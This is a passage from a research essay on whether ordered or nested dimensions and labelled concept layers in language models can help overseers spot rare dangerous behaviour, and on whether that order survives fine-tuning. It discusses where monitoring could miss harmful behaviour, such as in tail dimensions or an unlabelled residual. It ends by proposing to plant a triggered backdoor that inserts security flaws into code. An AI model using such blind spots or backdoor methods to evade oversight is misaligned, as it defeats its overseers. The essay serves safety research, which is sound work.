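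Ordered training addresses this mismatch between variance and the model's predictions, but not the mismatch between the model's predictions and safety, which is the one an overseer cares about. In their follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system can then perform an ordinary calculation while its internal activity reveals almost nothing about that calculation. They use this example to illustrate what is possible, not to describe how trained networks work.

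### When the prefix and the full model disagree

Comparing predictions at different widths seems useful for finding rare events. If a feature in the tail changes the output only once in 100,000 tokens, the prefix and the full model might make noticeably different predictions on that token. An overseer could investigate tokens where those predictions differ without knowing what the feature was.

The difficulty is that widths disagree all the time for ordinary reasons. Jin and colleagues compared the five widths of their smallest ShellElastic family on web text kept out of training. The earlier figure of 71 percent, the share of tokens on which some narrower model beat the full one, comes from an oracle, a procedure that looks at the correct token and then picks whichever width predicted it best. The individual widths also beat the full model surprisingly often:

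| Width | Better than the full model, share of tokens | Best of all five, share of tokens | Average gain over the full model when best, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39.0% | 22.7% | 0.39 |
| 640 | 42.7% | 16.3% | 0.28 |
| 768 | 44.9% | 15.1% | 0.20 |
| 896 | 46.7% | 16.4% | 0.13 |
| 1,024 (full) | – | 29.4% | – |

The last column comes from dividing each width's contribution to the oracle's gain by the share of tokens on which the oracle picked that width. When the smallest model was the best of the five, it typically gave the correct token nearly one and a half times the probability the full model gave it, so these differences aren't just rounding noise.

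They are also hard to use without knowing the correct token. The oracle's loss was 0.19 nats below the full model's, but none of the practical ways of combining the widths beat the full model. Averaging all five predictions raised the loss by 0.03 nats, and using the most confident width's prediction raised it by 0.07. Jin and colleagues also trained a small network to choose among the widths, but within 50 steps it put all its weight on the full model.

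An overseer needs to know which disagreements between widths deserve attention, even without knowing which width is right. Harmless disagreements could make these hard to find. If two widths predicted different next tokens 20 percent of the time, a 1,000-token answer would produce 200 alerts. Most would probably involve names, numbers and other details that a larger model predicts more accurately. The overseer would have to look for disagreements that were unusually large for the kind of text, or that concerned particular choices such as whether to refuse. No one appears to have tested whether either approach finds dangerous behaviour.

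Developers can also change how often the sizes agree. Godey and Artzi trained suites that stack wider models on narrower ones. By the end of training, agreement between their 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models on the highest-ranked next tokens was 5.7 percent higher than between separately trained models of those sizes. They attribute this to the shared weights and to the part of the loss that trains smaller models to imitate the largest. In their 200-million-parameter suite, increasing the weight on imitation steadily increased agreement, but the highest weight made every size worse at predicting text.

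Closer agreement between widths would reduce false alarms, but it could also suppress real ones. If a developer kept the imitation loss while training a model to behave in some harmful way, the smaller models would learn to imitate that behaviour, and a comparison between widths could miss it.

A separately trained model would provide a more independent check than a nested sub-model. When Jin and colleagues averaged the full-width predictions of two separately trained ShellElastic models, the loss fell by 0.056 nats, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. Averaging the nested widths of one model didn't help, partly because the narrower ones are weaker and partly because they share so much of their computation. A nested sub-model is still attractive for other uses because it takes almost no extra compute to run and its differences from the full model can be traced to particular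 blocks.

### Several features in one dimension

Even if the first dimensions contain the right information, an overseer may not be able to read it one dimension at a time. Ordering determines which information comes first but doesn't give each feature its own dimension.

Suppose a network stores three features in its first two dimensions. It can space their directions evenly around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first dimension is then 1 when the first feature is active and −0.5 when either of the others is, so −0.5 could mean either one. If the second and third features are active together, they add up to (−1, 0), and the second dimension is 0, as it would be if neither were active. The network can tolerate this confusion when the features are rare. If each is independently active on 1 percent of tokens, a given pair coincides on only 1 token in 10,000.

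The truncated losses might make this worse. They reward the network for making a short prefix useful by itself, and the network can do this by packing more features into the prefix. Superposition would then be densest in the dimensions an overseer reads first, though no one appears to have measured this in an ordered language model.

Dimensions can have mixed meanings even when the network has spare capacity. In the experiment with one easy and one hard question, most units in the last hidden layer responded to the easy feature. The easy feature tended to explain more of the activity even in units that carried information about the hard one. Someone who named each unit after its strongest response would find many units for the easy feature and might conclude that the hard one was missing.

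A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the first block could separate some of these mixtures, and a Matryoshka SAE could rank the resulting features. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that SAEs learn by minimizing squared error, which favours features with high variance. The SAE might therefore leave out a low-variance feature even if the model depends on it.

MLP neurons are a better place to look for individually meaningful units, because the network can't rotate them freely. If most neurons had one readable meaning, a model like MatFormer, which ranks groups of neurons, would give an overseer a roughly sorted list of concepts without an SAE. The list would still put neurons that help with common text ahead of those that matter only in rare and dangerous cases.

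### Choosing the concepts in advance

The most direct way to answer these objections is to decide what the early dimensions should mean and train the model accordingly. A concept bottleneck model does this by first predicting concepts that people have labelled, then using them to predict the answer. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include the colour of its breast and the shape of its beak. A person can check these predictions and correct any that are wrong.

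Checking every concept takes time, so Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) ranked them in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*. Before training, they choose concepts one at a time. Each new choice is the remaining concept c with the highest value of

I(c; y) − (1/|S|) Σ_{s ∈ S} I(c; s),

where y is the correct answer, S is the set of concepts already chosen, and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term favours concepts that help to identify the bird, and the second penalizes those that repeat earlier ones. For instance, once "has red breast" is on the list, "has red chest" adds almost nothing, so the next choice might be the shape of the beak.

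The network then learns to predict all the concepts, and separate classifiers learn to name the bird from prefixes of the list, such as the first 8, 16 or 32. The loss is

L = α L_concept + Σ_d λ_d L_d,

where L_concept measures errors in the concepts, L_d is the classification loss from the first d of them, and α and λ_d are weights. The concept labels hold each dimension to its intended meaning, and the nested losses make each prefix useful.

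Chen, Lin and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets. They report accuracy comparable to that of models trained separately for each number of concepts, with much less effort for the person making corrections. They also argue that this effort can grow with the logarithm of the number of concepts, K, rather than in proportion to K. They assume that the person checks concepts in order and stops once the prediction is right. If each prefix is r times as long as the last, and the chance of having to continue to the next is multiplied by γ each time, logarithmic growth requires γ = 1/r. For example, if the prefixes double in length, the chance would have to halve at each step.

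The fitted γ was 0.9636 on a set of bird photographs. If that figure applies to doubling prefixes, effort grows as K to the power 0.95 under the paper's formula, which is hardly better than checking everything. The logarithmic result would then hold only under more favourable conditions than those measured. The ranking may still save effort in practice, but the theorem would not explain why.

This method is useful for oversight because the ranking depends on a target the developer chooses. If y were a judgement about whether a request was dangerous, the first concepts would be those most informative about danger, regardless of how much they helped predict ordinary text. Rare cases would count for more if the developer included enough of them in the labelled data.

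One risk is concept leakage, where the exact value of a concept carries extra information that helps the classifier. Chen, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this can occur when a network learns the concepts and the final task together. For example, a dimension labelled "red breast" might take the values 0.91 and 0.93 for two species whose breasts are equally red. A person would read both as yes, but the model could use the difference to tell the species apart.

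### A language model with labelled concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a text model of this kind built by Guide Labs. It has 8 billion parameters and is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring hidden words in a passage. To train it, the team compiled more than 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents, then used an automated system to label over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts.

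The concepts sit between the last transformer layer and the readout. In outline, the score of a possible token y is

score(y) = Σ_i a_i (v_i · W_y) + r · W_y,

where a_i is the strength of concept i, v_i is its direction, W_y is the readout vector for the token, and r is everything the labelled concepts leave out. Because the score is a sum, an overseer can see how much each concept added to it, and can strengthen or suppress a concept by changing its a_i.

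This gives a different kind of ranking from ordered training. Ordered training produces one list for all text, with rare features near the end. Here an overseer could sort the concepts separately for each token by how much they contributed to its score. A concept that mattered on 1 token in 100,000 could then be at the top of the list on exactly that token. For rare dangers this is much more useful than a fixed order, provided the concept is among the 33,000. (SAE features allow a similar ranking in an ordinary model, with the limits on reconstruction described earlier.)

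Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of compute, and found that the module added a small performance penalty that did not grow with scale. On their measures, larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them for more of the output. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The paired runs are better evidence about the penalty, because the comparison with open models also reflects differences in data and compute.

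The concepts sit at the end of the network, so they can explain only the step from concepts to words. The decomposition is exact for that step, but the transformer layers that produce the concepts are as hard to interpret as before. An overseer could see that a medical concept raised the probability of a drug's name, but not why the model activated that concept.

The labels also describe text. A concept for deception learned from documents about deception should become active when the model writes about a fraud, but it might not when the model itself misleads a user in friendly, ordinary language. If the wording doesn't resemble the labelled examples, information about the deception may end up in the unlabelled remainder r.

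### Keeping labelled concepts apart from the rest

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter requirements. The model and its user must agree on what each concept means, the model must combine concepts in ways the user can follow, and the concepts must completely determine the output. For example, if a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the picture's background shouldn't change the answer.

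A developer can encourage these properties with a penalty in the loss or build them into the architecture. Barbiero and colleagues note that a penalty does not guarantee the properties, while a suitable architecture enforces them for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. In the experiments on slimmable networks, a penalty on mismatched hidden states did fail to make them match.

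A language model also needs to represent things that no list of concepts covers. Barbiero and colleagues call the part that handles them the residual, and propose isolating it so that it can't interfere with the interpretable part. They report that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque ones, and conclude that the usual trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design.

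Isolating the concepts from the residual resembles the barrier between the prefix and the tail in a block-triangular model, and it has a similar weakness. It keeps the concepts' meaning intact, but if the residual can still change the output, an overseer has to monitor the residual as well as the concepts. Preventing the residual from changing the output would limit the model to expressing what its concepts allow.

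A developer could combine the two approaches by training the first block of a triangular language model to predict labelled safety concepts. The labels would determine what the first block represented, and the triangular weights would prevent later dimensions from altering it within a forward pass. None of the designs above does this. Matryoshka concept bottlenecks have an order but classify images, and Steerling-8B models language but doesn't rank its concepts in a fixed order.

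Even then, the tail could hold its own version of a labelled concept, because it has access to the whole text as well as the first block, and the ordinary loss doesn't discourage copies. Earlier concept-based generators, which Madsen and colleagues describe as background, add a loss that pushes the unlabelled directions to be perpendicular to the labelled ones. This encourages the two parts to hold different information but can't ensure it. For example, if every hidden state has the form (x, x), the two axes are perpendicular but carry the same number.

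An overseer could check for this by changing a labelled concept and watching the output, much as Lampinen and colleagues did with their easy and hard features. If the model refuses a request because its "dangerous" dimension is active, switching that dimension off should make it more likely to comply. If its behaviour doesn't change, the label may be accurate, but the refusal depends on something else.

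## Would the order survive further fine-tuning?

Developers fine-tune a pretrained model before they release it, and often again later, so an overseer has to work with the fine-tuned model. Whether its first dimensions still hold the most important information depends on what produced the order. A loss on prefixes maintains the order only while developers keep training with that loss. The zeros in block-triangular weights are part of the architecture, so they can stay in place even when the loss changes, but they guarantee less than a full order.

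### An order that only a loss maintains

In the two-axis example, the data have variance 4 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, and training with truncation aligns the first latent with the horizontal axis, at θ = 0. Suppose a developer continues training on the same data but stops truncating. With both latents, the error is 0 at every θ, so its slope is also 0, training doesn't change the angle, and the order survives. But if some other change turned the latents by 30 degrees, the first would capture 65 percent of the variance instead of 80, and the full-width loss would not turn them back.

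Fine-tuning usually also changes the data. Suppose the new data have variance 1 along the horizontal axis and 4 along the vertical. The first latent now captures one-fifth of the variance instead of four-fifths. Even though no weight has changed, the order is backwards on the new data, while still correct on the old. An overseer checking whether the order has survived therefore has to specify which text it should hold on.

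If the developer keeps truncating, the order can adapt, though perhaps not quickly. When training drops the second latent with probability p, the expected error on the new data is

p(1 + 3 cos²θ),

which is lowest at 90 degrees, where the latents have swapped. But it is highest at θ = 0, where training starts, and the slope at the top of a hill is also 0. Under gradient descent with small steps, tan θ grows in proportion to e^(6pt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. With p = 0.5, a learning rate of 0.01 and an initial tan θ of 0.001, the latents take about 230 steps to turn 45 degrees. Halfway through those steps, they have turned less than 2 degrees. A short fine-tuning run could end before the order had caught up with the data.

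A language model also has to store what it learns during fine-tuning. Suppose later layers compute 2h₁ + h₂ from two dimensions of a hidden state. Gradient descent changes the dimensions in the ratio 2 to 1, so the first supplies four-fifths of the change in the output. Adam's first step changes both equally, so the first supplies two-thirds. If there were eight minor dimensions like h₂ instead of one, they would together supply two-thirds of the change under gradient descent and four-fifths under Adam. Real networks are more complicated, but this arithmetic suggests that many minor dimensions could together store much of what a model learns during fine-tuning, even if each matters little.

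### Zeros that stay in place

In a block-triangular model, fine-tuning keeps the tail from affecting the prefix only if the software holds the weights from tail to prefix at zero. Unmasked gradient descent can change them. In the earlier layer, where y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = x₁ + 3x₂, the weight from x₂ to y₁ is zero. Its gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to y₁, multiplied by x₂. If the input is (4, 5), the slope is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, one unmasked step changes the weight from 0 to −0.05. The second dimension then affects the first, and the model has lost prefix invariance.

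Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular and lightweight kind of fine-tuning, raises the same problem. It freezes each original matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable ones. That product is a sum of terms baᵀ, where a determines what the term reads from the input and b determines where it writes. Splitting both vectors at the boundary between prefix and tail gives b = (b₁, b₂) and a = (a₁, a₂). The block b₁a₂ᵀ carries information from the tail to the prefix, and it is zero only if b₁ or a₂ is zero. Each term must therefore either write only to the tail or read only from the prefix. Ordinary adapters don't have this restriction, so a developer would have to build it in or mask the product.

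Even with the zeros in place, importance can move into the tail. In Prefix-LM, the model's scores for the next token are a sum of contributions from the blocks. Under the full-width loss alone, every block's contribution receives the same gradient, p_K − y, where p_K is the full model's prediction and y is the correct token. The first block then has no reason to predict well alone. If the developer instead averages the ordinary loss over three widths, the gradient on the first block's contribution is

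[(p₁ − y) + (p₂ − y) + (p₃ − y)] / 3,

while the last block's contribution receives only (p₃ − y)/3. The first block now has to correct its own errors as well as those of the wider models.

ShellElastic would behave differently because it has a separate readout for each width. Fine-tuning at full width would change the features in the first block but leave the narrower readouts unchanged. The narrow predictions could then get worse even if the first block still held all the information required for them. A rise in a prefix's loss could therefore come from lost information or an outdated readout, and someone would have to retrain the readout to tell which.

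### Size and kind of fine-tuning

A small enough change to the weights can't change the order much, because the loss at each width changes smoothly with the weights. But the amount of fine-tuning varies widely. Zaccone and colleagues instruction-tuned Prefix-LM on 14 million response tokens, about one for every 6,400 tokens of pretraining. Wang and colleagues had 100 million pairs of search queries and web pages for fine-tuning m3BERT. The amount of data is only a rough guide to how far the weights move, because that also depends on the learning rate and on how much the new task differs from the old one.

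Low-rank updates, such as those made by LoRA, should disturb the order less than full fine-tuning. A rank-8 update can change a matrix's output along only eight directions, too few to rearrange hundreds of dimensions. But one direction might be enough to change whether a model refuses a request, so a LoRA run could leave the overall order nearly intact while putting the behaviour an overseer cares about among the least important dimensions.

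Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses according to the reward each one receives. In the simplest version, the gradient on the scores for each token is p − y, where y is now the token the model produced, multiplied by how much the response's reward exceeded the expected reward. This gradient enters the network in the same way as in supervised training, so any difference in how well the order survives should come from the texts, the number of steps and any added penalties. Developers often penalize the model for moving too far from its original output probabilities. That penalty doesn't protect the order, because rearranging the hidden states doesn't increase it if the output probabilities stay the same.

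Keeping the prefix losses is also more awkward in reinforcement learning. The full model generates the responses, so a narrower width would learn from text it might never have produced. A simpler option would be to train the full width on the reward and have each narrower width imitate the next larger one, as Prefix-LM does in pretraining.

### Models that kept their prefix losses

The available language-model experiments mostly show that an order can last when developers continue to train for it. Zaccone and colleagues, for example, instruction-tuned all of their model's parameters for two passes through a cleaned version of Alpaca, a set of instructions with example responses, and averaged the loss equally over three widths. The narrower widths remained useful afterwards. On a benchmark of open-ended questions, with a language model judging the answers, a system that chose a width for each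 token matched the quality of the fixed middle width with 70 percent of the computation. Zaccone and colleagues don't report a version tuned only at full width, so it's unclear whether the prefix losses were necessary.

Taghibakhshi and colleagues avoided the problem by adding Star Elastic's nested sizes to a model that had already finished its reasoning training. They later compressed the weights to 4 bits and retrained on about 5 billion tokens to recover the lost accuracy. They again sampled all three sizes during this retraining, so the nested model never trained without them.

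The models with 30, 23 and 12 billion parameters kept 98.7, 99.0 and 100.3 percent of their accuracy when compressed to 8 bits without retraining, so rounding the shared weights harmed the two smaller models no more than the largest. This is weak evidence that the order would survive fine-tuning, because fine-tuning pushes the weights consistently towards new behaviour, while rounding errors have no consistent direction.

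A developer could copy the Star Elastic schedule and impose the order last. An overseer would then have an ordered model at release but no order to use during fine-tuning, when some dangerous behaviour might first appear. Imposing the order also takes a long training run (160 billion tokens for Star Elastic), which could change the behaviour the overseer wants to study.

Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Sub-Space Networks for Large Language Models*, come closer to testing what a full-size loss does on its own. They replace a weight matrix W with a product BA. To run the layer at a lower rank r, they keep the top r rows of A, together with the r columns of B that match them. The numbers in Ax thus form an ordered bottleneck inside the layer. They first tried this on a small classifier for images in ten classes:

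| Loss used in training | Accuracy at full rank | Average accuracy at lower trained ranks | Average accuracy at ranks not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank only | 87% | 48% | 57% |
| Full rank plus a lower rank | 88% | 79% | 81% |
| Same, plus a penalty on differences between the two ranks' scores | 87% | 64% | 64% |

They trained each classifier from scratch, so the one in the first row had no order to lose, and the results don't test decay. They do suggest how much worse the short prefixes might perform if fine-tuning erased an order completely. The last row suggests that an extra penalty may be a poor way to preserve the order, since the plain loss on a lower rank worked much better without it.

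They then applied the method to four pretrained language models with between 0.5 and 2.8 billion parameters. They factored each MLP matrix by singular value decomposition, which lists a matrix's components from strongest to weakest. They then fine-tuned the models on a classification task with losses at two ranks. On Pythia-2.8B, halving the computation lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. The components also stayed sorted by size, with about 1 percent or fewer out of place.

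Rauba and van der Schaar credit this order to their parameterization and training objective, but the initial decomposition could explain much of it because it had already sorted the components. In one matrix, the components' sizes fall from 3.14 to 1.41 over 1,024 positions, an average step of less than 0.002. They could have stayed in order only if fine-tuning hardly changed their relative sizes. The comparison model was an ordinary model whose rows and columns had never been sorted. A more informative control would start from the same sorted factors and fine-tune them only at full rank. It would also need to measure the loss at each rank, because size is a poor substitute for importance here.

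### What m3BERT's fine-tuning comparison tests

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned m3BERT in two ways. In one, they trained a separate copy for each vector length, with the loss on that length alone. In the other, they trained a single copy on the sum of the losses at 32, 64, 128 and 768 dimensions. They did the same with three encoders that had ordinary pretraining. All the models used only the first third of their layers. The figures are the percentage of Bing queries for which the relevant page was among the top 100 results:

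| Model | 32 dimensions, own copy | 32 dimensions, shared copy | 768 dimensions, own copy | 768 dimensions, shared copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m3BERT (ordered pretraining) | 58.34 | 58.25 | 66.33 | 65.36 |
| mBERT | 57.46 | 57.12 | 65.39 | 64.26 |
| mE5 | 57.18 | 56.91 | 65.39 | 63.99 |
| ModernBERT | 57.10 | 56.34 | 65.34 | 64.11 |

The comparison measures how much keeping an order during fine-tuning lowers a model's score. For m3BERT, the drop was negligible at 32 dimensions and about one point at full width, slightly less than for the other models. A developer who cares mainly about the full model would notice the one-point drop, although giving the full-width training loss more weight might reduce it.

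The table also suggests that fine-tuning on this much data can create an order by itself. mBERT had no order from pretraining, yet it scored only 1.1 points below m3BERT at both 32 and 768 dimensions when both were fine-tuned with the summed loss. m3BERT therefore had no extra advantage at 32 dimensions, where ordered pretraining should have helped most. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in architecture and training data. Still, if fine-tuning can put useful information in the first 32 dimensions of a model pretrained without an order, it can probably also replace what ordered pretraining put there.

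None of these figures shows whether an order survives fine-tuning without a loss to maintain it. To test this, someone would have to take the copy of m3BERT fine-tuned only at 768 dimensions, cut its vectors to 32, and repeat the search. A score near 58 would mean the order had survived almost intact. Doing the same with mBERT would show how well 32 dimensions perform in a model that never had an order. Wang and colleagues had already trained both copies, so the test would have needed no further training.

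*MatFormer* offers a more direct comparison in image classifiers. It pretrains a large vision transformer on one image collection and fine-tunes it on another, testing every combination of nested and ordinary training across the two stages. Nested pretraining led to more accurate and more flexible encoders, and nested fine-tuning made it even easier to extract good smaller models. This is consistent with the idea that some of the nesting survives ordinary fine-tuning but benefits from continued nested training. However, MatFormer orders groups of MLP neurons, so its order may not behave like one in the residual stream.

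Prefix-LM, Star Elastic and the nested subspace language models all kept training their smaller sizes, so none of them shows what happens to an ordered language model when developers stop training those sizes.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A first test on Google's Gemma 3n would take little compute. A researcher could fine-tune the larger E4B model with the ordinary loss, extract the smaller E2B from it, and compare that with an E2B extracted before fine-tuning. If the newly extracted model had learned the new task without losing its general ability, the nesting would have survived. But Gemma 3n has only coarse nesting, mainly of neurons and layers, so a fuller experiment needs models whose residual-stream dimensions are ordered.

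The researcher would pretrain three models of about a billion parameters on the same text: a block-triangular model with prefix losses, a dense model with prefix losses, and an ordinary model. Fine-tuning the dense model with prefix losses would show how long an order lasts when only those losses produced it. Applying PCA to the ordinary model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning would show how an order added after pretraining changes.

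Each model would then go through four kinds of fine-tuning:

1. Short instruction tuning of all the weights.
2. The same instruction tuning with LoRA, masked where necessary to preserve the zeros.
3. Longer supervised training on specialized text, such as computer code.
4. Reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check.

The researcher would run each of these with the full-width loss alone, with prefix losses at every step, and with prefix losses at one step in ten. The last condition tests whether occasional prefix losses are enough to keep an order with little extra compute. With three random seeds, this makes 108 runs. If each used as many response tokens as Prefix-LM's instruction tuning, the total would be about 1.5 billion, less than 2 percent of the 90 billion tokens used to pretrain that model. Longer runs and reinforcement learning would add to this, but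 pretraining the three models would probably still take a large share of the compute.

The basic measurement is the gap between the loss at each width and the loss at full width, before and after fine-tuning. The researcher should measure it on both pretraining text and the new data, since an order can hold on only one of them. They should also retrain each width's readout with the layers frozen and measure the gap again. If a gap grew by 0.3 nats and retraining the readout removed 0.25 of that, most of the information would still be in the prefix.

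Probes need a similar check after fine-tuning. An existing probe might fail because the property has moved to later dimensions or because it now lies along a different direction within the prefix. Training a new probe at each prefix width would distinguish the two. An overseer can fix the second problem by retraining the probe on fresh labels, but fixing the first requires reading more dimensions.

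To find where a new behaviour is stored, the researcher has to plant one. For instance, some fine-tuning data could teach the model to put a security flaw into a program whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. In the block-triangular model, the researcher could then combine the weights that compute the first block in either the original or the fine-tuned version with the weights that compute the later blocks in the other. Suppose the original model inserts the flaw 1 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model 95 percent. If the fine-tuned first block with the original later blocks did so 90 percent of the time, and the original first block with the fine-tuned later blocks only 5 percent, the behaviour would depend mainly on changes to the first block. The reverse result would mean that it depended mainly on changes to the later blocks. If neither combination produced the behaviour,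 it would need changes to both.

The planted behaviour should appear at several frequencies. If the trigger phrase occurs in only one prompt in 100,000, the order could pass every test based on average loss even though the behaviour is stored in the lowest-ranked dimensions. This could happen even if the researcher had kept the prefix losses during fine-tuning.
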